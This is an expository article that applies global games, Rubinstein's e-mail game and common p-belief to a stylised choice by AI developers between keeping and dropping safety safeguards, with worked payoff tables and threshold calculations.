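# Global games and the choice between restraint and racing among AI developers

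## Two AI developers and two stable outcomes

Global games are models in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a global game, each player would like to do what the others do, but each has slightly different information about the relevant facts. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these models in 1993 and showed that slight private doubt about the facts can leave a single outcome where exact knowledge would allow several. Economists have since applied them to bank runs, currency crises and debt pricing. In a bank run, a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too, even from a bank that would survive if everyone stayed calm.

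Companies that build advanced AI systems may face a similar problem. Each may be willing to bear the cost of safety measures only as long as its rivals do. Either general restraint or general racing could then sustain itself. No published work appears to apply a global game to AI safeguards, so the two-developer example below is an illustration. It slightly modifies a game that economists devised for investment decisions.

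### Safeguards and payoffs

A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance of an AI system causing serious harm, whether through misuse, theft or the system's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several, including filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and bounties for outsiders who find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Such measures take money and staff time, delay releases and turn some customers away. Some companies' policies also include a competitor clause, which makes safeguards depend on what competitors do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable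 safeguards. Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' risk reduction when it has strong evidence that they are doing it well.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or drop their safeguards without seeing the other's choice. If the rival keeps its safeguards, keeping is worth θ (theta) more to a developer than dropping. Economists call such a quantity the fundamental. Here it is the benefit of fewer accidents, less legal exposure and more customer trust, minus the cost of the safeguards, so it can be negative. If the rival drops its safeguards, the advantage of keeping falls to θ − 1, because the careful developer falls behind. A developer also gains 1 when its rival keeps its safeguards, whether or not it keeps its own, since an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

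| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1+θ, 1+θ | θ−1, 1 |
| A drops | 1, θ−1 | 0, 0 |

The payoff units are arbitrary. The penalty for being the only developer to show restraint resembles Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

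Apart from one change, this is the opening example in Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), which they take from Carlsson and van Damme. In their game, two players decide whether to invest. Investing earns θ if the other player also invests and θ−1 if not, while staying out earns 0. The developers' version adds 1 to a player's payoff whenever the rival keeps. A developer's own choice doesn't affect that 1, so its incentives are unchanged, but the addition creates a common interest. When θ is slightly negative, investors stay out and lose nothing by it, whereas developers both drop and end up worse off than if both had kept.

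### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the left, because a driver who switches sides alone gains nothing and risks a crash. The developers' equilibria depend only on how much more a developer earns by keeping than by dropping, which is θ if the rival keeps and θ−1 if the rival drops.

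With θ between −1 and 0 both numbers are negative, and dropping is best whatever the rival does. Take θ = −0.5. Against a rival that keeps, a developer earns 1 by dropping and 0.5 by keeping; against a rival that drops, it earns 0 by dropping and −1.5 by keeping. Both therefore drop and get 0 each, although they would have had 0.5 each if both had kept. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual dropping is its only equilibrium. (Below −1 the dilemma disappears, because both developers would rather both drop than both keep.)

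When θ is above 1, both numbers are positive, so keeping is best whatever the rival does. At θ = 1.2, a developer that keeps while its rival drops earns 0.2, but would earn 0 if it dropped too.

Between 0 and 1 the signs differ, so a developer does best to keep if its rival keeps and to drop if its rival drops. Both are better off if both keep than if both drop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any one of them can catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter whose partner leaves to chase a hare gets nothing.

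The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with fines, because a developer would race even if it were sure its rival would show restraint. In a stag hunt, a developer that trusts its rival to show restraint needs no fine. A 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, concludes that a treaty against building superhuman AI would not, strictly speaking, need enforcement, and that the hard part would be verification and assurance. Writers disagree about which game real developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to advocates of racing and rejects it, while *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-theoretic scenarios, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The answer may change as the danger grows. In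 *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms over time and find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, only pacing (holding development back so that safety can keep up) when it is high, and both in between.

### How sure of its rival must a developer be?

Put θ at 0.4, inside the stag hunt range. The payoffs become:

| | B keeps | B drops |
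|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1.4, 1.4 | −0.6, 1 |
| A drops | 1, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

If both developers keep, switching to dropping would lower a developer's payoff from 1.4 to 1. If both drop, switching to keeping would lower it from 0 to −0.6. Neither developer gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are equilibria, but each developer's payoff is 1.4 higher when both keep.

Now let p be the probability that a developer gives to its rival keeping. Keeping earns 1.4 with probability p and −0.6 otherwise, which averages to 2p − 0.6. Dropping earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to p. Keeping is at least as good when 2p − 0.6 ≥ p, that is, when p is 0.6 or more. The same steps for any θ give 2p + θ − 1 for keeping and p for dropping, so that keeping pays only if

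p ≥ 1 − θ.

A developer with θ = 0.9 will keep on a 10 percent chance that its rival does, while one with θ = 0.1 wants to be 90 percent sure. (Exactly at the threshold a developer is indifferent, which gives a further equilibrium at θ = 0.4: each developer keeps with probability 0.6, at random. It is a precarious one, since the slightest change in either side's expectations tips that side firmly towards keeping or dropping.)

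A developer with no idea what its rival will do might think it equally likely to keep or drop. With θ = 0.4, keeping then earns 0.4 on average and dropping earns 0.5. Dropping is therefore risk-dominant, which in a symmetric two-player game means it is the best action for a player who thinks the other equally likely to take either action. If half a stag feeds a hunter's family for four days and a hare feeds it for three, a hunter who thinks his partner as likely to desert as to stay can expect two days of food from hunting stag and three from hunting hare. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, though a shared stag would feed both families better. For the developers, dropping is risk-dominant when θ is below 1/2, and keeping is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2.

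John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their test also covers players with unequal payoffs. For each equilibrium, it multiplies what the two players would each lose by being the only one to leave, and it selects the equilibrium with the larger product. At θ = 0.4 the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for mutual keeping and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for mutual dropping, so the test selects mutual dropping.

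The size of the shared benefit does not affect this calculation. Suppose a rival's safeguards were worth 10 to a developer instead of 1. Each developer would then earn 10.4 if both kept their safeguards and still 0 if both dropped them. But a developer that dropped its safeguards against a careful rival would earn 10, so the threshold would stay at 0.6 and dropping would remain risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten deliberately required that two games have the same risk-dominant equilibrium if players respond in the same way to every belief about each other.

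When one equilibrium is better for everybody and the other is risk-dominant, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) gave precedence to the better one, on the ground that rational players can rely on each other's rationality. By this argument, each developer can see that mutual restraint is best for both, and that the other sees this too. But whether the developers can rely on each other in this way is the question at issue. A developer cannot infer from its own payoffs alone that its rival will choose restraint with probability 0.6. Harsanyi later came to a similar view and gave up the precedence. His replacement theory, in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and uses those measures to estimate which equilibrium is most probable.

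Research on repeated play also supports risk dominance. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, modeled populations whose members play such games repeatedly, mostly adjusting to what others have been doing but occasionally making mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another would be better for all. This is some evidence for how conventions settle over many rounds, but weaker evidence about two companies that may face such a decision only a few times.

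Talking may not get the developers to the better outcome either. Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a similar stag hunt, and it also applies to these payoffs. A developer gains from its rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself. It gets 1.4 instead of −0.6 if it keeps, and 1 instead of 0 if it drops. So even a developer that intends to drop has a reason to promise that it will keep, and its rival, knowing this, learns little from the promise. Still, a developer that expects its rival to believe the promise would rather honour it, for a payoff of 1.4 instead of 1. But that expectation is a belief about the rival's beliefs, and the rival must in turn judge whether the developer holds it.

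### Beliefs about beliefs

Higher-order beliefs are beliefs about what others believe, including what they believe about one's own beliefs, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go to the floor the other will choose. The wife's favourite floor is therefore little help to the husband unless she expects him to look there, and she will expect that only if she thinks he expects her to go there.

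The developers at θ = 0.4 are in a similar position. Each keeps only if it thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to keep. A must therefore think it at least 60 percent likely that B thinks it at least 60 percent likely that A will keep, while B's view of A depends on what B thinks A believes about B, and so on indefinitely. Two developers can both be willing to keep, and each can know that the other is willing, yet both may still drop because each suspects that the other doubts its willingness.

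A fact is common knowledge when no such doubt remains at any level: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who arrive for a class, each having heard that the instructor will be late. This is not yet common knowledge, because each student may think that nobody else knows. If one student mentions it aloud in front of the others, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each now knows that the rest know, and knows that they know that too.

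If A and B had common knowledge that both will keep, each would have reason to keep, and the same holds for dropping. Common knowledge of the payoffs alone favours neither outcome. Morris and Shin trace this kind of indeterminacy to two assumptions that theorists make for convenience: that the fundamentals are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each player is certain what the others will do. Under those assumptions, two well-informed developers with θ at 0.4 may both keep or both drop, and neither would be making a mistake given what the other does.

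## 1989: why knowing of a rival's commitment is not enough

When the payoffs are common knowledge, both outcomes remain possible at θ = 0.4. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that the same may not be true for developers who almost have common knowledge, even with dozens of levels of "A knows that B knows" in place. His two players confirm each other's messages over a slightly unreliable e-mail system, and they act as if they had never communicated, however many confirmations get through.

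The game is closely related to an older puzzle from computer science, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hilltops can defeat the enemy in the valley only if the enemy is unprepared and both generals attack together. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger, who may be captured on the way. The second sends back a confirmation but cannot know whether it arrived, so the first must confirm the confirmation, and so on. If neither general will accept any risk of attacking alone, no number of messages is enough for them to attack. Rubinstein's players would accept some risk, since they want only the best payoff on average, but they fail too.

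### The e-mail game with two developers

The example below recasts the game for developers A and B. It follows Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), where one action is always best in the bad state. According to Harvey Lederman's survey *Common Knowledge* (2017), Rubinstein's original game was slightly different and his result slightly weaker.

Suppose a coin toss settles whether safeguards are expensive or affordable. If they are expensive, θ is −0.5 for both developers, and dropping them is best whatever the rival does. If they are affordable, θ is 0.4. Only A learns which. When θ is 0.4, A's computer automatically e-mails B. This message amounts to a commitment by A to keep its safeguards if B does. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's confirms that confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε (epsilon) of being lost, here 1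 percent, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses whether to keep its safeguards.

| Messages sent | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ = −0.5, so A's computer sent nothing | 0.5 |
| 1 | A's first message went missing | 0.005 |
| 2 | B's confirmation went missing | 0.00495 |
| 3 | A's reply to the confirmation went missing | 0.0049 |

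The table continues without end. B cannot tell the first row from the second, because in both it has received nothing, and it also cannot tell the third from the fourth. A cannot tell the second row from the third, because in both it has sent one message and heard nothing back.

When θ is −0.5, A knows it and drops. If B has received nothing, it is 99 percent sure that θ is −0.5, in which case it would lose 1.5 by keeping. B would gain at most 0.4 by keeping, and only if θ is 0.4 and A keeps. So B drops too.

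Now suppose that θ is 0.4 and A has had no confirmation. Either A's message went missing, which had probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that A's own message was the one that failed is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

or about 0.5025. If it did fail, B has received nothing and will drop. The chance that B keeps is thus at most 0.4975, and A needs 0.6. A drops, even though it knows that θ is 0.4.

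If B has received A's first message, it also knows that θ is 0.4. But if it has heard nothing since, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.5025 that its confirmation was lost. A would then be in the position just described and would drop, so B drops too. The argument repeats for A when it has received one confirmation, for B when it has received two messages, and so on without limit. When θ is 0.4, the computers send 100 messages on average before one fails, yet both developers drop and get 0 each instead of 1.4.

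The last sender always thinks it slightly more likely that its own message failed than that the reply did, because its own message had the first chance to fail. More reliable e-mail does not remove this problem, because as ε shrinks, the greatest chance that the rival keeps rises towards one half but never reaches it. The confirmations would continue for ever and give the developers common knowledge only if ε were exactly zero. Even if θ had only a 1 percent chance of being −0.5, a B that received nothing would still put the probability of the bad state at about one half, which is enough to make it drop and start the chain.

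### Where the unravelling stops

The result depends on how confident a developer has to be that its rival will keep its safeguards. At θ = 0.6, a 40 percent chance is enough. If A has sent one message and heard nothing, it thinks there is a 49.75 percent chance that B received it. That is above 40 percent, so if B keeps its safeguards whenever it has received the message, A does best to keep its own. Once B has the message, it knows that A knows the state and will keep. So there is again an equilibrium in which each developer keeps its safeguards as soon as it knows that they are affordable, and in that state both keep them 99 percent of the time. It is still an equilibrium for both to drop their safeguards, but the confirmations no longer rule out the better one.

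The threshold is θ = 1/(2 − ε), slightly above one half, so in this game faulty communication destroys mutual restraint almost exactly when dropping is risk-dominant.

A change in payoffs can therefore restore the equilibrium in which both developers keep their safeguards at θ = 0.4. Suppose a regulator fined a developer 0.25 for dropping its safeguards while its rival kept them. A developer would then keep its safeguards if it put the probability of its rival doing the same at 0.6/1.25, or 0.48, or higher. Morris and Shin get the same effect for their generals by making both suffer when only one attacks.

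Binding rules agreed in advance would also work. Suppose that, before the coin toss, A bound itself to keep whenever θ is 0.4, and B bound itself to keep whenever it received at least one message. When θ was 0.4, both would keep 99 percent of the time, and A would average 1.38. Morris and Shin point out that generals who follow orders can succeed in the same way. The problem arises when each player is free to reconsider after seeing its messages and bears the loss if it acts alone.

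### What counts as common knowledge

David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about customs, such as the meanings of words, that people follow because they expect others to. His account starts from a public state of affairs, such as an announcement in a room, which gives everyone present reason to believe that it happened, that the others noticed it, and that some further fact is true. If people also know that they reason alike, every higher level of belief about one another's beliefs follows by implication, even though no one could think through infinitely many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", since what he had defined need not be knowledge, or even true.

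Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition of common knowledge in 1976. It divides all the ways the world might be into groups for each person, where a group contains possibilities that the person cannot tell apart. A person knows a fact if it holds throughout the group containing the actual world. A fact is common knowledge between two people if it holds in every possibility that can be reached from the actual world by any number of steps, where each step joins two possibilities that at least one of them cannot tell apart. Aumann used the definition to prove that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now disagree about how likely something is.

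In the e-mail game, it never becomes common knowledge that θ is 0.4, however many messages the computers send. After 40 messages, both developers know that θ is 0.4, and each knows that the other knows. But one developer cannot rule out that only 39 were sent, and if 39 had been sent, the other could not rule out 38. The same reasoning continues down to zero messages, which is the bad state, where θ is −0.5.

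Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge. Lederman imagines Alice and Bob looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Alice cannot rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob could not rule out that it looked 298 cm tall to Alice. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that it is not even common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Daniel Immerman replies that the argument fails if both know that no masts are between, say, 100 and 300 cm tall. A forum essay, *Contra Common Knowledge*, argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than people usually think. The sailboat argument closely resembles the next step in the theory, in which each player has slightly imprecise evidence about θ itself.

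### Common p-belief

If strict common knowledge is so rare, something weaker must explain how people coordinate. The e-mail game shows that a large number of levels of knowledge is not enough. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) kept all the levels but replaced knowledge at each one with belief of at least a chosen probability. They were responding to an early version of Rubinstein's work and to Aumann's, according to *Relaxing Common Belief* (2021). For a probability p, say 0.6, a fact is common p-belief when each person thinks it at least p likely to be true, thinks it at least p likely that all of them think so, and so on without end. Each person then also thinks it at least p likely that the fact is common p-belief.

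Take two developers who have each learned that θ is 0.4. If this is common 0.6-belief between them, each can plan to keep on exactly that condition. Each then thinks it at least 60 percent likely that the condition holds for its rival too, and that is all the confidence it needs. (A developer that still had doubts about θ itself would need to be surer, because keeping alone at θ = −0.5 costs 1.5 instead of 0.6.)

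No finite number of confirmations produces this condition. Once the first message arrives, both developers believe with probability at least 0.6 that θ is 0.4. Until the first confirmation also arrives, however, A thinks B probably has not received the message, so A does not yet believe with probability at least 0.6 that both of them believe it. The confirmation establishes this second level of belief, but each further level takes one more message, and there are infinitely many levels. The same is true for any p of one half or more.

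Without the confirmations, A's computer sends one message and nobody expects a reply. Once the message arrives, B is certain that θ is 0.4, and A is 99 percent sure that B has heard. That makes θ = 0.4 common 0.99-belief, and there is an equilibrium in which both keep. A never knows that B knows, so the developers have fewer levels of knowledge than they would after a single confirmation. They can still coordinate because A expects no reply, so silence gives it no reason to doubt that B has heard.

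When p is below one half, a fact that is likely enough at the start is also likely to be common p-belief. Morris and Shin report this result, by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, for players who begin with the same probabilities. If a fact has probability 1 − δ, it is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). With p at 0.4, a fact that is 99 percent likely is common 0.4-belief at least 97 percent of the time, however badly the players communicate. There is no such guarantee when p is 0.6.

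Even common p-belief does not always let players act on what they know. Morris and Shin imagine their two generals in peacetime, choosing where to meet on a main street that runs from an open-air bar to a restaurant. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather, but each also wants to be exactly where the other is. One general sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is occasionally wrong. Each adjusts his position slightly to allow for forecast errors, then the other adjusts in response, and the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same spot in all weather, however rare the errors. Developers choosing how strict to be on a sliding scale might likewise settle on a rigid standard that ignores much of what they know, if each wants to match the other exactly.

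### Private assurances and public commitments

Lederman's survey uses examples from Daniel Greco to show the difference between private and public information. A professor asks each of her students to write down the name of a US state without conferring. Each wins $10 if they all write the same state and it is not the one they are in. If she first tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, "Maine" is the obvious answer. If she whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, every student knows where she grew up but has no reason to expect the others to write "Maine". She could also whisper to each student that she is telling everyone, but that only this student knows that. Each student would then know that the others had been told, but would still be unsure what the others expect.

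The same goes for assurances between AI companies. Suppose A tells B privately that it will keep its safeguards if B does. B tells its board and replies that it is willing too, but then wonders whether its reply reached the decision-makers at A. Another call might settle that doubt, but A could then wonder whether B had received its confirmation. If A instead makes the commitment in a meeting with B, each can see that the other has understood, and neither needs further confirmation. With θ at 0.4, the developers could tolerate a fair chance that one of them had missed the point, provided that each was at least 60 percent confident of the commitment, at least 60 percent confident that the other was that confident, and so on.

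In theory, a single private e-mail that called for no reply would do just as well. But a company that sends a private assurance and hears nothing back may well wonder why. Private messages are also less effective with more than two developers, because B cannot see what A has told C. Morris (2000) finds in *Faulty Communication* that the e-mail result can persist among several players even if they meet publicly, as long as they never all meet at once.

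In one of Michael Chwe's models of how such patterns of communication affect collective action, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three take part. Each person knows how willing their own contacts are, and everyone knows who is in contact with whom. If the contacts form a square, each person knows that two others are willing, which makes three, but not whether those two also know of enough willing people, so nobody revolts. If one link is moved so that three people are all in contact with one another and the fourth is in contact with only one of them, the three revolt. Both networks have four links, but only the triangle gives its members common knowledge that enough of them are willing.

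In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe applies the idea to ceremonies and mass media. People at a public ceremony learn something and also see that everyone else there has learned it. He explains expensive television advertising in a similar way. A new kind of computer is worth more to each buyer if many others buy it. Super Bowl viewers know that millions of others are watching, so advertising the computer during the game is more effective than the same number of separate viewings would be.

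Making a commitment public does not answer Aumann's objection to promises. The computers in the e-mail game report θ truthfully and automatically, but a developer can say what suits it. A public commitment therefore also needs a penalty for breaking it or an easy way to check it, such as an outside evaluator whose findings both companies read. If A bound itself unconditionally, B would need to be only 60 percent sure that A was bound. But a developer that makes its safeguards depend on its competitors has not bound itself unconditionally, so its rival must again consider what that developer believes.

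Uncertainty about timing can prevent joint restraint, just as lost messages can. Morris and Shin discuss a case in which every message arrives, either at once or after a short delay, with equal probability, and the two sides have no common clock. Suppose the developers must choose when to start keeping safeguards at θ = 0.4. At the earliest moment when B might have started, A thinks it equally likely that B has and that B has not. Keeping safeguards would gain A 0.4 if B has started and lose it 0.6 if B has not, an average loss of 0.1, so A waits out the delay. B reasons the same way and also waits. No pair of starting times satisfies both, so neither ever starts. A published starting date that both had seen would solve the problem.

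### Would anyone reason like this?

Rubinstein himself found the result hard to believe as a prediction. He thought a player whose screen showed 17 messages would surely go ahead. He suggested that the conclusion seems paradoxical because mathematical induction is not part of everyday reasoning. Experiments cited in Lederman's survey support this. People did little better than chance at remembering statements with six nested levels of belief, of the form "she thinks that he thinks that she thinks".

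He also noticed that the result depends on the exchange having no fixed end. If everyone knows that the computers stop after, say, ten messages, whoever sends the tenth is 99 percent sure that it arrived, and whoever receives it has no further reply to wait for, so both can keep their commitments. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (2001) reached a similar conclusion by making messages costly to send or to read, so that people stop confirming or stop paying attention before much doubt builds up. Real companies do not exchange confirmations forever, which weakens any direct application of the game to them.

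Lederman (2017) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* that the fault lies in assuming that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If each suspects that the other might go ahead without having worked through the argument, coordination becomes possible after a few messages. In the developers' game, the suspicion need not be strong. Suppose A has received exactly one confirmation. There is a 50.25 percent chance that A's latest message was lost, in which case a fully calculating B would drop. But if there is a little more than a one in five chance that B would keep anyway, simply because it knows that θ is 0.4, the total probability of B keeping can reach the 0.6 that A needs. Richmond Thomason disputes Lederman's appeal to a commonsense notion of rationality, and would look instead at how people actually deliberate and come to share attitudes.

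None of these objections removes the difficulty, since a developer that needs 60 percent confidence in its rival still needs a basis for that confidence. In a later retrospective, *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge*, Morris grants that such puzzles may seem remote from practical concerns but argues that they help explain how people coordinate under uncertainty. In 1993 Carlsson and van Damme found the same unravelling without an endless e-mail exchange, in a more ordinary situation where two players each have a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

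## 1993: how slight private doubt leaves a single outcome

A developer cannot observe θ directly, so it must estimate how much its safeguards will save by preventing accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, and how much they will cost. Its rival makes a separate estimate from separate evidence, and the two will rarely match exactly. Carlsson and van Damme showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that in a game with two players, two actions each and two stable outcomes, small differences of this kind leave only the risk-dominant outcome.

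Suppose that in the developers' game θ is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 3. Each developer sees a private signal, which is θ plus an error of its own that is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If θ is 0.4, A might see 0.37 and B 0.46, and neither sees the other's figure. Both know how the errors are distributed.

The proof needs two assumptions about payoffs. First, there must be a dominance region at each end, meaning a range of θ where one action is best whatever the rival does. Here the regions lie below 0 and above 1, and θ might have fallen in either. Second, keeping must become more attractive as the rival becomes likelier to keep. That holds here, because keeping gains a developer θ minus the probability that its rival drops. A developer's best estimate of θ is simply its signal x, so its expected gain from keeping is

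x − (probability that the rival drops).

### Elimination from both ends

If A's signal is below 0, A drops, because it would expect to lose by keeping even if B were certain to keep. The same goes for B.

Now suppose A's signal is 0.05. A would keep if it were sure that B would keep too. But B's signal may be up to 0.2 higher or lower than A's, and there is a 28 percent chance that it is below 0, in which case B drops. A's expected gain from keeping is therefore at most 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23, so A drops too. For any signal x between 0 and 0.2, the chance that the rival's signal is below 0 is (0.2 − x)²/0.08. This chance is greater than x whenever x is below about 0.107, so every developer with a signal below that must drop.

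Given that conclusion, a developer with a signal of 0.15 has to allow for a rival below 0.107, which will certainly drop, and the same calculation now rules out keeping for every signal up to 0.186. The argument also works in reverse, downwards from 1. A developer above 1 keeps, so a developer slightly below 1 has a good chance of facing a rival that keeps, and so on.

| Round | Must drop if signal is below | Must keep if signal is above |
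|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.405 | 0.595 |

The two columns close in on 0.5. Only one rule survives, a threshold strategy: keep if the signal is above 0.5 and drop if it is below. (At exactly 0.5 a developer is indifferent.)

When θ is 0.4, both signals lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so both developers drop. Each gets 0 but would have got 1.4 if both had kept, and each can tell from its own signal that both would be better off with mutual restraint.

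If the errors were at most 0.01 either way, the columns would still meet at 0.5. Each round would rule out a smaller range of signals, so it would take about 70 rounds instead of nine to rule out keeping at a signal of 0.4. With errors of up to 0.1 and θ at 0.45, each developer has a one in four chance of a signal above 0.5, so 37.5 percent of the time exactly one of them keeps and bears the loss of being alone. Such mismatches become rarer as the errors shrink, because they can happen only when θ is very close to 0.5.

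### The developer on the threshold

There is a much quicker way to find the threshold. Suppose both developers use the same threshold k, and one receives a signal of exactly k. Its rival's signal is as likely to be above k as below, so the rival keeps with probability 1/2, and keeping gains k − 1/2. A developer at its threshold must be indifferent, so k = 1/2.

The shortcut shows only that 1/2 is the one threshold the developers could share. The elimination also rules out stranger rules, such as keeping only for signals between 0.6 and 0.7, and explains why both dominance regions matter to developers that are nowhere near them. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) call this "remote influence" in a companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, meaning that to know what to do at one signal, a player has to know what players would do at signals far from it.

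Because the distribution of θ is flat, the threshold is exactly 1/2 however large the errors are, as long as they do not reach the edges of the range. For other smooth distributions, Morris and Shin prove that the threshold approaches 1/2 as the errors shrink, because a smooth curve is nearly level over a short enough stretch. This result can fail when public evidence about θ is accurate compared with the private signals.

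The shortcut also shows how far a change in payoffs moves the threshold. With the e-mail game's fine of 0.25 for dropping while the rival keeps, a developer on the threshold expects to pay half the time if it drops, so the threshold falls by 0.125, to 0.375. If the errors are smaller than 0.025, both developers now keep at θ = 0.4. Mutual restraint is then the only outcome, whereas in the e-mail game the same fine made it possible again but left mutual dropping as an equilibrium too.

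The two developers need not be alike. Daisuke Oyama's lecture notes *Global Games* (2024) contain a short proof that covers cases where they require different levels of confidence in each other before keeping their safeguards. A developer at its own threshold assigns some probability to its rival being above the rival's threshold. If the distribution of θ is flat, the two developers' probabilities add up to 1, whatever thresholds they use. In the limit, both therefore keep their safeguards at a given θ if the levels of confidence they require there add up to less than 1, and both drop them if the levels add up to more. For example, a developer that must be 60 percent sure of its rival keeps its safeguards if the rival needs to be only 30 percent sure of it, but drops them if the rival also needs to be 60 percent sure. This condition is the same as Harsanyi and Selten's test of multiplied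 losses.

### What the developers know at θ = 0.4

Suppose both signals are 0.4 and each is off by at most 0.1. A knows that θ is between 0.3 and 0.5, well inside the stag hunt range. A also knows that B's signal is at least 0.2, so A knows that B knows θ is positive. But if B's signal were 0.2, B could not rule out that A's signal was 0, and with a signal of 0, A could not rule out that θ was negative. So A does not know that B knows that A knows the game is a stag hunt. If the errors were at most 0.01, the developers would have 20 levels of such knowledge, but not a 21st. This is the sailboat argument from the debate on common knowledge, applied to a game.

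The weaker standard of common p-belief fails as well. At θ = 0.4 each developer needs 60 percent confidence. With signal errors of up to 0.1, a developer can be 60 percent sure that its rival's signal is above some value only if its own signal is at least about 0.021 above that value. Each further level of belief therefore requires a signal 0.021 higher than the last. If both signals are 0.4, the developers have 18 levels of 0.6-belief that θ is positive, but common 0.6-belief requires infinitely many levels, and no signal is high enough for that. Morris and Shin show that with normally distributed errors, it is never common p-belief that θ exceeds any given number, for any p above one half.

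The developers could compare estimates, but each would have a reason to exaggerate. Morris and Shin, following work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris, change the investment game as the developers' version does, by giving each player a bonus when the other invests. If the bonus is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and invest whenever it is worthwhile for them jointly. If the bonus is positive, as it is for the developers, who each get 1, Aumann's objection to promises applies to these reports as well. Fully truthful reports can then no longer bring about the best outcome, though partly informative talk may still improve on silence.

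### More than two developers

Carlsson and van Damme's stag hunt paper extends the result to any number of hunters. Each hunter can take a hare, for a payoff that doesn't depend on the others, or join the stag hunt, which pays more the more hunters join. All are slightly unsure how much a hare is worth. After the elimination, each hunter treats every possible number of companions, from none to all of the others, as equally likely, and joins if the hunt then pays more on average than the hare. If the hunt succeeds only when all n hunters join, and a share of the stag is worth 1, that average is 1/n.

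Carlsson and van Damme did not write about AI, and there appears to be no published version of what follows. Suppose that n developers have identical payoffs and choose at the same time. Keeping is worth θ more than dropping if all the others keep, and θ − 1 if even one of them drops. Their signals have independent errors of the same kind, and θ could have fallen anywhere in a wide range. For a developer on the shared threshold, the others all keep only if its own signal is the lowest of the n. Its signal tells it nothing about its rank, so the probability of that is 1/n, and it expects to gain θ − (1 − 1/n) by keeping. The threshold is therefore

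1 − 1/n.

The value of θ above which developers keep their safeguards is 0.5 for two developers, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. At θ = 0.7, two developers would keep their safeguards and five would drop them, even with the same technology, costs and benefits.

The increase comes from the assumption that one defector spoils restraint for everyone. Some competitor clauses do call for evidence about all leading competitors, but a developer might well tolerate a single careless rival. If it needs at least m of the others to show restraint, the same reasoning gives a threshold of m/n. With five developers, the threshold is 0.6 if each needs three of the four others and 0.4 if each needs two. In the case Morris and Shin treat, where each additional investor adds the same amount to the payoff, the threshold stays at 1/2 for any number of players. The number of companies therefore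 matters only through how much damage the first defector does to the rest.

With more than two players the global game also parts company with the older theories of equilibrium selection. Carlsson and van Damme compare their own approach with three of them. Translated to five developers who all have to keep, the four approaches differ only in the probability that a developer gives to all four rivals keeping:

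- Werner Güth's 1990 theory treats the four as if they will all act alike, with even odds, which puts the threshold at 0.5.
- Harsanyi and Selten's theory has each rival keep independently with probability θ, so the threshold is where θ⁴ = 1 − θ, about 0.72.
- In the global game the probability is one fifth, and the threshold is 0.8.
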